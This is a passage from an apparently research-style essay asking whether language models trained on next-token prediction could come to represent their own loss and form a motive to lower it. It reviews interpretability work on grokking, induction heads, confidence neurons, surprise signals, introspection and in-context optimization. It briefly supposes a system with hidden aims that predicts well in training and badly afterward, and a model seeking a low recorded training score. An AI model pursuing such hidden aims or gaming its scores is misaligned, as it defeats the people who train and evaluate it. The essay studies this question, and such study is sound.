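All of these are toy calculations or toy networks. Their numbers don't carry over to a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, because it has nonlinear units, connections that skip layers, and weights that serve many computations at once. But the calculations do show that a computation that starts weak won't necessarily end weak, even if it is redundant. The outcome also depends on how the network is trained.

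### Weight decay and a circuit that was redundant

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, on top of the gradient step. In the two-weight path, decay of strength λ changes the growth equation to du/dt = 2u(error − λ). A path then grows only while the error it could remove exceeds λ, so training erases a computation if the most error it could remove is less than λ.

Decay also changes the competition between paths that serve the same function. If λ is 0.01, an established path settles where the remaining error is 0.01, because growth and decay balance there. They also balance for a weak path that needs just as much weight for the same effect, so the ratio between the two paths stays the same. But if the weak path gets twice the effect from the same weights, the error of 0.01 counts double for it. It then grows at a rate of 2u(0.02 − 0.01), and the established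 path shrinks as it does. The weak path takes about 345 units of t to grow a thousandfold, but it eventually replaces the established one. A weak path with half the effect would lose half its strength every 69 units.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed a takeover of this kind in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using Adam with strong weight decay and 30 percent of all possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the rest. About 10,000 passes through the data later, it abruptly began to answer unseen pairs correctly, a phenomenon known as grokking.

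The researchers took the finished network apart and worked out how it adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and reads off where they end up. It does this at five frequencies in parallel. The researchers then measured how much of this machinery was present at each stage of training. In one measurement, they kept only those five frequencies in the network's output scores. In another, they removed those frequencies and recorded how much worse the network did on the pairs it had trained on.

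For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not use the frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400 it came to depend on them more and more, although its scores on both seen and unseen pairs barely changed. The apparently sudden improvement came after most of this growth, between 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues describe the process as "gradual amplification of structured mechanisms".

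For most of its growth, the rotation circuit was nearly redundant on the training pairs because memorization had already removed almost all the error. It grew anyway because it needed less weight than memorization did. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, reports a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which memorizing and generalizing circuits differ in efficiency and compete under weight decay. Their explanation also predicted new effects, which experiments confirmed.

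This complicates any argument that training will leave a redundant computation unchanged, because the computation may still grow if it does the same job more efficiently. Modular addition is an extreme case, however, because the network was trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times and had time to perfect a wasteful solution.

### New machinery in language models

The induction head is the best-known mechanism that researchers have watched appear in language models. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the current token is "Mrs", the head raises the score of "Okafor". This normally takes two heads in different layers. One marks each token with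 the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find the token that came after "Mrs".

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was 1 to 2 percent of training for the large models. At the same time, the models got better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower their loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with the natural logarithm). In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of this benefit. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

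One-layer models never formed induction heads, because they have no second layer to use the marks. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a single head could compare the current token with a blend of each earlier token and its predecessor. With this change, one-layer models also acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Training can't strengthen a connection that the architecture doesn't contain, but where the connection existed, a random network with no working induction head developed one.

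An induction head resembles a path through several weights in a row, because each half has little use without the other. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a simplified transformer on a minimal task and proved that training moved its weights within only 19 dimensions. In the experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the input length. Training can also reduce the role of an established computation. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), heads in the first layer directly reduced the loss early in training, but by the end, cutting their direct link to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

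Recent work studies the thousands of features a language model forms, rather than single mechanisms. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something recognizable in the text, such as a word boundary or a grammatical role. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. They extracted features separately at seven points, from before the first update to the end of training, and matched features across those points if they responded to the same tokens.

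Fifty-one features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one persisted through most of training. Of these, 73 percent in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger were present by step 1,000 of 143,000. The definition of persistence partly explains why so many appeared early, because a feature had to be stable at four of the six later checkpoints and so had to exist by step 40,000. Removing all the persistent features at once raised the loss by 0.90 nats in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger.

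These results give some support to Turner's "easier" claim. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the random network, before any update, which suggests that training amplified an existing trace. The other two thirds had no trace that the method could detect. Both groups ended up as features the model relies on. A feature's influence on the rest of the network kept changing even when its responses settled early. Resetting each persistent feature's outgoing direction to its value at step 1,000 did about as much damage as removing the feature, so most of the useful connection was built over the remaining 99 percent of training.

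Other features form late in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks features through training with a crosscoder, a tool that fits one shared set of features to several snapshots of a model. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones came later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares a Pythia model with a billion weights after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Detectors for particular tokens faded, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and strengthened, some after accuracy had stopped improving. A crosscoder can miss a faint precursor, so these results don't prove that any feature began from nothing. But the argument about loss requires a precursor strong enough to be useful already, and these studies give no sign that language models need one.

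### What replaces premise 2

Premise 2 combines two claims. The first is that a loss motive has to work from a loss representation, which follows from the definition of the motive and still holds. The second is that training can strengthen such a motive only in a network that already has the representation, and this claim does not hold.

In the two-weight path, w can stand for how strongly a unit tracks the model's own expected loss, and v for how strongly the output uses that unit. The same growth equation holds, so the representation and its use could grow together from an accidental correlation in the starting weights if using that correlation improved the predictions. The example of "bank" and "boat" works the same way.

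Premise 2 should therefore be replaced by the condition that training can build a computation if the architecture contains a path for it and strengthening that path from a small beginning reduces error that nothing else removes. A weak beginning slows growth, and a long chain of weak parts can take longer to grow than the training run lasts. If something else already removes the error, plain gradient descent with small steps tends to leave the new computation about as far behind as it started, while Adam, large steps or weight decay may not. Someone who wants to show that a loss motive won't form has to show that acting on one would leave the model's predictions no better than modelling the text does. The absence of a loss representation at the start of training isn't enough.

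## Whether a language model can represent its own loss

A predictor that starts training without a representation of its own loss might still acquire one. Whether this is possible depends on which of at least four quantities "its own loss" refers to, because a network has different access to each.

### Four things called "its own loss"

The model from the earlier example reads "The vet examined the" and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "parrot" 0.1. Its *current loss*, the loss on the word it is now predicting, will be 0.36 if the next word is "dog", 1.61 if it is "cat" and 2.30 if it is "parrot". The model computes the probabilities from the text so far in a forward pass, a single run through the network. The next word is not an input to that run, and the training program compares it with the prediction only afterward. A forward pass can therefore contain an estimate of the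 current loss but not the loss itself.

The *expected loss* is the average of the possible losses, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

(0.7 × 0.36) + (0.2 × 1.61) + (0.1 × 2.30) ≈ 0.80 nats

This quantity is the entropy of the forecast. It depends only on the forecast, so the network has the information it needs to compute it. But it equals none of the three losses that can occur, and it matches the average loss only if the forecast is accurate. Suppose that vets in documents like this one examine dogs 50 percent of the time, cats 30 percent and parrots 20 percent. The average loss is then 1.12, and the network could not calculate from the forecast alone how far this is from the entropy.

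Once the document has continued with "parrot", the 2.30 is one of the model's *past losses*. The word is now part of the input, and the network made its forecast one position earlier. Attention heads can read the activity at all preceding positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains in its outline of the transformer. But a head can read only what the layers below it computed at those positions, so it can't read the finished forecast, which comes out of the last layer. An unfinished forecast may be enough to estimate the loss. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reads a forecast out of every layer by applying the network's final output step to the intermediate activity, and computes the loss of each layer's forecast on the word that followed. A network could therefore work out its past losses at least approximately.

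The *recorded loss* is the number that the training program computes, treated as a fact about the world. Backpropagation uses this number to change the weights, but the network never receives it as input. A network can learn without introspection that developers score language models by cross-entropy, because textbooks in its training data say so, and later training can teach it to say the same about itself, also without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the similar example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

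The current loss and the recorded loss are the same number in ordinary training, but they differ in the faulty evaluation that checks every prediction against "banana". There, a model that gives "rain" a high probability would have a low expected loss, while the program would record a loss of 9.21.

### Finding a signal and showing that it matters

Researchers look for such a quantity by recording a network's activity and checking whether a simple calculation can recover the quantity from it. If it can, the quantity is decodable. To find out whether the network uses it, they have to change the activity and see whether the output changes too. One way is steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activity while the network runs. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a decodable signal may be epiphenomenal, meaning it is present in the activity but has no effect on the output.

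*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a signal that may be of this kind. Its author could decode whether a model's answer would be correct before the model gave it. The author then tried seven ways of choosing a pattern to steer the model with, but none consistently changed how often it succeeded on new questions. One raised the reward during training but did no better than a random pattern on 12 held-out tasks. The tests were small, and a better pattern might exist.

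### Confidence in answers

The expected loss is a good estimate of the actual loss when the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested the calibration of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often each option was correct. Calibration was worse when "none of the above" replaced an option, because even the largest model avoided that answer.

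A later theoretical paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), predicts that training on cross-entropy will produce calibration if the model can tell what kinds of answers it is likely to give. It doesn't predict this for models after reinforcement learning. The Anthropic models trained with reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, although a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities fixed most of the problem.

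Calibration is a property of a model's outputs, so it doesn't show that anything inside the network represents the expected loss. Kadavath and colleagues went further. They had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, then trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, what share of the answers would be correct. That share approximates the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so its negative logarithm is roughly the loss on that answer if only one wording counts as correct.

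In one example, the researchers asked the model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The added output predicted an 18 percent success rate, which corresponds to a loss of 1.71. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78 percent, or a loss of 0.25.

On new trivia questions, the added output scored 0.864 at separating those the model could answer from those it couldn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When trained only on trivia, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on completing stories.

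The added output might have learned only which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models with 12 billion weights and different training text on questions that only one of them got right. Each model predicted more success on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right, but the differences were small (0.463 against 0.408 for one model and 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). The predictions therefore partly reflected what the particular model could answer, but general difficulty probably accounted for much of them.

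This experiment shows at most that the information can be decoded from the network's activity. The researchers trained the whole network along with the added output, which may have created some of the signal they found, and they did not intervene on the activity.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened on the activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They gave it factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They averaged the model's activity on 25 questions where it was confident, subtracted the average on 25 where it was not, and used the resulting direction to steer the model on 500 questions. The model abstained less often when steered toward confidence and more often when steered away from it, so its behaviour depends on activity in this direction.

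It is less certain what that direction represents. To choose the 50 questions, the researchers measured confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. A direction derived from that gap might push the model toward or away from abstaining without representing how likely it is to be wrong. Their other evidence makes this less likely. In all four models they analyzed, confidence measured before there was an option to abstain predicted which questions the model later declined. The effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors they tested, such as the question's topic. But these models were all assistants trained further after next-token prediction, so the results don't show what prediction alone produces.

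### Neurons that lower confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons in several models trained only on next-token prediction, including GPT-2 and Pythia. These last-layer neurons have large outgoing weights that point in directions with almost no direct effect on the output. The neurons affect the output through layer normalization, which rescales the network's activity to a standard size. An active entropy neuron adds to the total activity, so the rescaling shrinks everything else, including every token's score.

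Shrinking the scores makes the forecast less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. In the vet example, halving every score turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The expected loss rises from 0.80 to 1.02. If "dog" comes next, the actual loss is now 0.65 instead of 0.36, but if "parrot" comes next, it is 1.62 instead of 2.30.

One such neuron in GPT-2 Small hedged in this way. It slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and reduced the large losses on confident mistakes. The researchers then gave the model sequences in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice. During the second copy, they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activity in the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that fixing any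 of three such neurons at its average raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium, and that the neurons no longer worked in a version of the model without layer normalization.

These interventions show that the network uses the neurons, but not that the neurons represent loss. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the induction heads, which detect repeated text, the neuron in GPT-2 Small became much less active. They offer preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to an internal signal that text has repeated. A neuron could lower confidence whenever text repeats because repeated passages sometimes break off. This would keep the loss down even if the neuron reflected only that fact about documents and contained no estimate of the loss.

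The same paper also describes token frequency neurons, which shift the model's predictions toward or away from the overall frequency of each token. Common tokens are a sensible guess when the context gives little guidance, so these neurons also adjust confidence. As with the first group, it is unclear whether the network is tracking its own uncertainty or only features of the text that make prediction hard.

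### A signal of surprise

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It looks separately for representations of past losses and expected losses, mainly in two versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The base version had only next-token training, while the assistant version had also gone through post-training, which turns a predictor into a chatbot.

They recorded the activity at layer 21, grouped it by the model's loss on the latest token, which they call surprise, and averaged the activity within each group. In both versions, the averages formed a curve ordered from low surprise to high. The base version read ordinary web text, so a representation of loss in the "past" sense can be decoded from a model that has only learned to predict.

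They also tested how surprise affects the next forecast. They held the text fixed, appended a token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how much the entropy of its forecasts changed. The change increased approximately linearly with the token's relative excess loss, which is its loss minus the entropy of the forecast before it, divided by that entropy. For "parrot", the relative excess is (2.30 − 0.80)/0.80, or about 1.9, while for "dog" it is about −0.6. The slope was similar in both versions.

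This relationship doesn't require a surprise signal, because an unexpected word itself changes what could plausibly come next. The researchers therefore left the text alone and steered the model's internal activity instead. Steering it toward the average for high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering it toward the average for low surprise lowered it. Averages from the base model had the same effect. The size of the shift roughly matched the size of the surprise they steered toward.

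The expected loss was just as decodable but responded differently to steering. When the researchers steered the assistant version across 0.93 nats of represented entropy, the actual entropy of its forecasts moved by only 0.04 nats on chats and 0.06 on web text. The fitted slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, whereas a signal that controlled the forecast would have produced a slope near 1. The two tests weren't quite alike, since the researchers steered layers 0 to 39 for surprise and only layers 4 to 20 for entropy. They also didn't run the entropy test on the base version. Still, the result is consistent with the entropy signal being a by-product of making a forecast and having little influence on it.

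The surprise signal may not be about the model's own loss. Tokens with a high loss also tend to be rare or to mark a change of subject, and an average over them will include those features. Steering toward that average might lead the network to represent the text as unusual, which would be ordinary data modelling. A stronger test would use passages on which two models make different predictions, and check whether the signal in each model follows that model's own losses where the two models' losses differ. Kadavath and colleagues made nearly the same comparison for trivia.

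### Asking the model

If a model could accurately report its own losses, that would be evidence that it had access to them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested something close to this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model's total loss on the tokens of a sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the sentence. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers calculated which sentence each model gave a higher probability. They then asked the model which was better English and compared the two results.

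They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Most models did well by either method, but the answers and the probabilities often disagreed, with agreement around 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more informative test compared very similar models, such as two copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the similar model's. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also found no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities.

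The researchers never asked the models for their losses. A model might have access to its losses and still answer a question about English from what it has learned about grammar. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also points out that the conclusion rests on null results, and that other researchers have found some models can learn to predict their own hypothetical outputs unusually well.

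Assistants can report some internal changes. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a pattern for some concept to a model's activity at one of ten positions in a fixed text, then asked the model which position they had changed, if any. Three models with 4, 8 and 12 billion weights found the right position in 54, 44 and 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. Random patterns of the same size did not produce accurate reports. The reports depended on a small group of attention heads. When the researchers reset the output of those heads to its normal value, the models reported fewer changes. The success rates are for 100 concepts drawn from the 300 that had worked best in preliminary trials, so they probably overstate performance on concepts in general.

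In experiments like this one, the intervention can change the model's report directly, without the model reading its own state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this problem causal bypass. A planted concept also disturbs the model much more than predicting a word badly does.

A model may fail to report a state that it has. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced what it calls a pain state in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and could still be decoded at the point where the model formed its answer. But the model reported it hardly more often than in matched control conditions, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points. So the null results of Song and colleagues cannot rule out a loss representation.

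G. and Lindsey found a similar separation for surprise. They gave the assistant an open question, such as one asking it to think of a food, and started some of its answers with words it had produced for a narrower question, such as one about haggis. They then asked it whether anyone had supplied the opening, and Llama could often tell. They could reverse its verdict by replacing the stored activity from the user's question with activity from a different question. The part of this change that lay in the surprise and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, and the rest of the change reversed it by itself. So a model can have a surprise signal that affects its forecasts and still use other activity to answer a question about its own text.

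### What is left of the claim

The claim that a predictor does not represent its loss is too broad. It holds for the exact current loss, which no forward pass can contain. But a predictor can represent its past losses, at least if representing something means carrying information about it. Surprise can be decoded from a base model, and steering along that signal changes the next forecast. The expected loss can also be decoded, but there is little evidence that the forecast depends on it.

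A defender can still say that none of these signals is about a training score. The surprise signal compares a word with a forecast, and a network could carry it without containing anything about training programs. In the "banana" evaluation, the model could not tell from that signal alone that the program records 9.21. To work that out, it would have to combine its forecast with the notice at the top of the file and what it had read about machine learning. A model motivated to lower the recorded number would have to make that connection, and none of these experiments tests for it.

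The defender can no longer say that a predictor has no information about its own errors. The stronger defense is premise 3, under which such information matters only if acting on it improves the predictions. Steering shows that the surprise signal changes how confident the next forecast is, but it doesn't show whether this improves the forecast.

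## When information about loss improves predictions

If a model already computes the best forecast it can from the text, adding a desire for low loss does not change its output, so the loss stays the same and gradient descent does not reinforce the desire. This is the best point in the credit-assignment argument, and it holds even though updates can strengthen parts of a model that weren't already reducing the loss.

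A motive that changed a perfect forecast would make it worse, and the gradient would oppose the change. If "stove" follows the kettle sentence half the time, raising its predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.60 and scaling down the probabilities of the other words to match adds 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.02 nats, to the average loss.

The post *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* applies similar reasoning to power-seeking. A model that answers every science question correctly cannot choose its answers to steer people, because changing any answer would make it wrong. The post also notes that it is hard to tell whether a model is optimal. A system with other aims might predict well throughout training and badly only afterward.

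The same difficulty applies to a desire for low loss. If the desire changes no output during training, gradients neither favor it nor remove it, though weight decay might remove it if it needs weights of its own. The argument also assumes the model already has a forecast, but the model has to produce that forecast first, and information about loss can help.

### Two sources and their losses

Suppose a predictor can't tell whether a text comes from a cookbook or a laboratory manual. It has a forecast for each possibility and initially weights them equally. The cookbook forecast gives each of the next three tokens a probability of 0.5, and the manual forecast gives each 0.1.

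| Tokens seen | Cookbook loss | Manual loss | Odds for cookbook | Weight on cookbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 5 to 1 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 4.61 | 25 to 1 | 0.962 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 6.91 | 125 to 1 | 0.992 |

By Bayes' rule, the predictor should multiply each source's starting weight by e raised to minus that source's accumulated loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The losses after three tokens differ by 4.83 nats, so if the sources started with equal weights, the cookbook now has about 125 times the manual's weight (e^4.83 ≈ 125). Suppose the cookbook forecast gives "butter" a probability of 0.40 and the manual forecast gives it 0.02. The predictor would give "butter" 0.21 with equal weights and 0.397 with the updated weights. If "butter" comes next, the update reduces the loss from 1.56 to 0.92 nats.

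So information about loss can improve a prediction. But the predictor is using the losses of two internal hypotheses as evidence about who wrote the text, which doesn't require a preference for low loss. A defender of the argument can also fairly call this data modelling, because e^(−loss) is the probability of the observed words under that hypothesis.

The predictor's own mixed forecast gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.433 and 0.485, for a total loss of 2.76. That total alone isn't enough to determine which source did better.

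In other cases, a model's own past errors are useful. Suppose half the scanned books in a collection are clean and half are garbled. The word the model ranks first is right 90 percent of the time in clean books and 50 percent in garbled ones, so at the start of a book the model should give that word a probability of 0.70. If its top-ranked word is then wrong three times in a row, the odds are 125 to 1 that the book is garbled, and the best probability falls to 0.503. A model that stayed at 0.70 would incur about 0.08 nats of extra loss per token on average. The surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found in Llama makes the next forecast less confident, so it could produce this adjustment, although the model might also recognize a garbled book from its spelling.

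A representation of loss can improve predictions in ordinary training by helping the model work out what kind of text it is reading. Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that this never happens. Premise 3 still holds as a rough rule, because the gradient reinforces a computation only for its effect on the predictions. Under that rule, the gradient can still reinforce a representation of loss when it improves them.

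Transformers can learn to weigh hypotheses like this on artificial text. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on the last few. The number of previous tokens that matter varies between chains, and the model has to infer it from the sequence. The paper constructs a two-layer transformer whose second layer estimates how often each token follows each other token. Those estimates give the sequence's log-likelihood under each hypothesis, which is the negative of that hypothesis's accumulated loss. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), other researchers have built a transformer that exactly implements context-tree weighting, a statistical method that mixes forecasts from shorter and longer contexts according to how well each has predicted. Networks with at least two layers also learned the task through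 training.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a related task. The next token depends on one of several earlier positions, and the network has to infer from a single sequence how often each position matters. Mirror descent is close to the calculation above. For weights that add up to 1, its usual form multiplies each weight by e raised to minus a multiple of that weight's gradient.

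A model can sometimes adapt to a text without information about its losses. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the best predictor for one kind of Markov chain uses only counts of which tokens followed which, without comparing any prediction with what happened. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and "b" has followed "a" three times out of four. The simplest version of the rule adds 1 to each count, so it gives "b" a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 4/7 after the next "a".

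### An optimizer inside the forward pass

The two-source predictor selects between forecasts it already has. A network could also build a new forecasting rule as it processes a text, and improve the rule by reducing its errors on the text so far. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) looked for this ability in small transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

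The items were lists of numbers instead of words. In the simplest task, a random matrix turned each item into the next, with a little noise, and every sequence had its own matrix. A network couldn't memorize the matrices, so it had to infer the current one from the items it had seen. The researchers proposed that the network holds an estimate of the matrix in its activity and takes gradient steps to reduce the estimate's squared error on the pairs of items seen so far. The network's trained weights stay fixed.

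In a version with single numbers, the sequence begins 2, 1, 0.5, and each prediction is Φ times the number before. With Φ = 0, the predictions for the second and third numbers are too low by 1 and 0.5, so the loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is 0.625. The gradient is −(1 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = −2.5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises Φ to 0.25 and lowers the loss to 0.156. A second step raises Φ to 0.375 and lowers the loss to 0.039. Further steps bring Φ closer to the correct value of 0.5.

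The researchers proved that one layer of simplified attention can perform exactly one such step. They then trained a one-layer network of this kind and found almost the same algorithm in its weights. The evidence is less direct for standard transformers, which are harder to analyze. A three-layer transformer's prediction error fell over a sequence almost exactly as it did for three steps of an optimizer the researchers had designed, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven steps. They had tuned the optimizer to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers. The next item in the sequence was also easier to decode from deeper layers, as expected if each layer improves the prediction.

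The early layers joined each item to the one before it, as the first half of an induction head does, and this gave later layers the pairs they needed. Another algorithm might produce similar error curves, so it is fair to say that the standard transformers appear to optimize, but the evidence for the one-layer result is much stronger.

Here too, next-token training builds a computation that reduces an error, and the network doesn't need to start with such a computation. But the error is that of a temporary model of the sequence. In the one-layer construction, the network computes the correction that would reduce this error but not the total error itself. Von Oswald and colleagues caution that their sequences are far from language and that the phenomenon needs more study outside such controlled settings.

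### Do language models learn this way?

Language models can adapt to examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) thought earlier research had supported the claim that some set of weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent as it reads, but not the claim that models trained on natural text do so.

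Some of that research trained networks on long rows of worked examples of a single type of problem. This objection is weaker against the sequence-prediction experiments, which used ordinary next-item training, though all the sequences came from a few artificial families. Shen and colleagues also noted that at the size of LLaMA, a Meta language model, the hand-built solution would need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99 percent zeros. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros, but this rules out only one arrangement of weights, and others might perform the same computation.

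Their most direct test used the order of examples. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than they did after fine-tuning on the same stories, even with order-sensitive optimizers. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so it gives the same result in any order. However, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model, the gradient construction becomes an online method with a fixed step size, which processes examples in turn and may never reach the best solution. Such a method would naturally depend somewhat on order, though perhaps not as much as LLaMA did.

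LLaMA also learned less from a few examples when it was fine-tuned on them. After fine-tuning on eight news stories, it labelled 42 percent of new ones correctly, and it needed 512 stories to reach 69 percent. Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole model with fine-tuning one set of weights in a single layer. They couldn't search every smaller model that LLaMA might contain, and they concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

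Later evidence has not settled the question. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, studied how a sentence such as "gave the ball to the child" makes a model more likely to use the same structure again. The effect was larger when the verb usually takes the other structure, "gave the child the ball", so more surprising examples had more influence. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found this pattern. Zhou (2024) first presented the work as *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Gradient-Based Learning?*, which concluded that humans and language models both use gradient-based processing.

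Surprise alone can't establish that, because Bayesian weighting produces the same pattern. Evidence that favors a hypothesis by 5 to 1 raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.36, but from 0.90 only to 0.98.

In a follow-up experiment, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal. They recorded Llama-2-13B's activity at the verb after it had read example sentences, averaged these activity vectors, and added the average to the model's activity on a new sentence. This made the model favor the structure in the examples. They could decode from the vectors the gap between the structure the verb usually takes and the one that had appeared. When they edited that signal, the model's preference shifted as an error-driven account predicts, at least from layer 15 onward. But unedited vectors had a smaller effect after surprising examples,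 whereas in ordinary reading surprising examples have a larger effect. The signal could therefore influence the output, but it wasn't producing error-driven learning in this setup. It might do so through activity at other words, which they didn't record.

A comparison with standard classifiers gives some evidence against the idea that language models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same examples from six text-classification datasets. On average, the language models' answers agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than with logistic regression trained by gradient descent. When the examples were less relevant, the language models often outperformed both classifiers. With ten examples from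 a set of film reviews, the language models scored between 90 and 93 percent, while the classifiers scored 72 and 73 percent. Narnoli and Surdeanu think the models rely on what they learned in training in such cases. They tested only one very simple gradient-based classifier, so the result doesn't rule out a more complicated inner optimizer.

*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that in-context learning keeps a rich representation of the input, while fine-tuning suppresses features that the task doesn't need. This is evidence against treating in-context learning as a form of fine-tuning, but it bears less on whether some small inner model takes gradient steps. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that research linking in-context learning to gradient descent has relied largely on simplified attention or on prompts made of input-output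 pairs, and most text is not a list of such pairs.

The two-source example holds whichever account of in-context learning is right. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists averaging over hypotheses as a separate explanation, and that method uses the hypotheses' losses without any gradient steps. Only the nearest-neighbor and counting accounts don't involve losses, and a large model may well combine several methods.

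A model can also use scores written into its input. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave language models earlier outputs along with their scores and found that the models shifted toward the high-scoring ones. They proved that attention can combine examples in proportion to their rewards, much as a policy-gradient method does, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. A score in the prompt is more text for the model to condition on and has no special connection to the loss used to train its weights.

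### Putting effort where the loss is high

A network has limited capacity, so it might predict better if it used more of that capacity on difficult tokens. A standard transformer runs every token through the same number of layers, so it can't do extra computation for a hard one unless it writes out reasoning first. But it can use its layers differently at different tokens.

Suppose a mechanism for looking up facts lowers the loss by 1 nat on the tenth of tokens where the prediction is still uncertain halfway through the network, but raises it by 0.05 nats on all other tokens. Left on all the time, the mechanism lowers the loss by an average of 0.055 nats per token. If the network switched it on only when the unfinished prediction had high entropy, the average reduction would be 0.1 nats. Training would then favor a connection from expected loss to the switch. These numbers are invented, but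 next-token training doesn't rule out such a case.

Expected loss is still a poor guide to where more computation would help. The last digit of a winning lottery number has an expected loss of 2.30 nats, and no amount of computation will lower it. The last digit of a long sum has the same expected loss before the network does the arithmetic and almost none after. The useful quantity is how much of the loss computation can remove, and features of the text, such as a plus sign, may indicate this better than the entropy of the network's forecast.

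Attention heads read activity from earlier positions, so a network can also learn to make a slightly worse prediction at one position if it uses the same capacity to store information that improves several later predictions. This lowers the total loss without making the remaining text itself more predictable.

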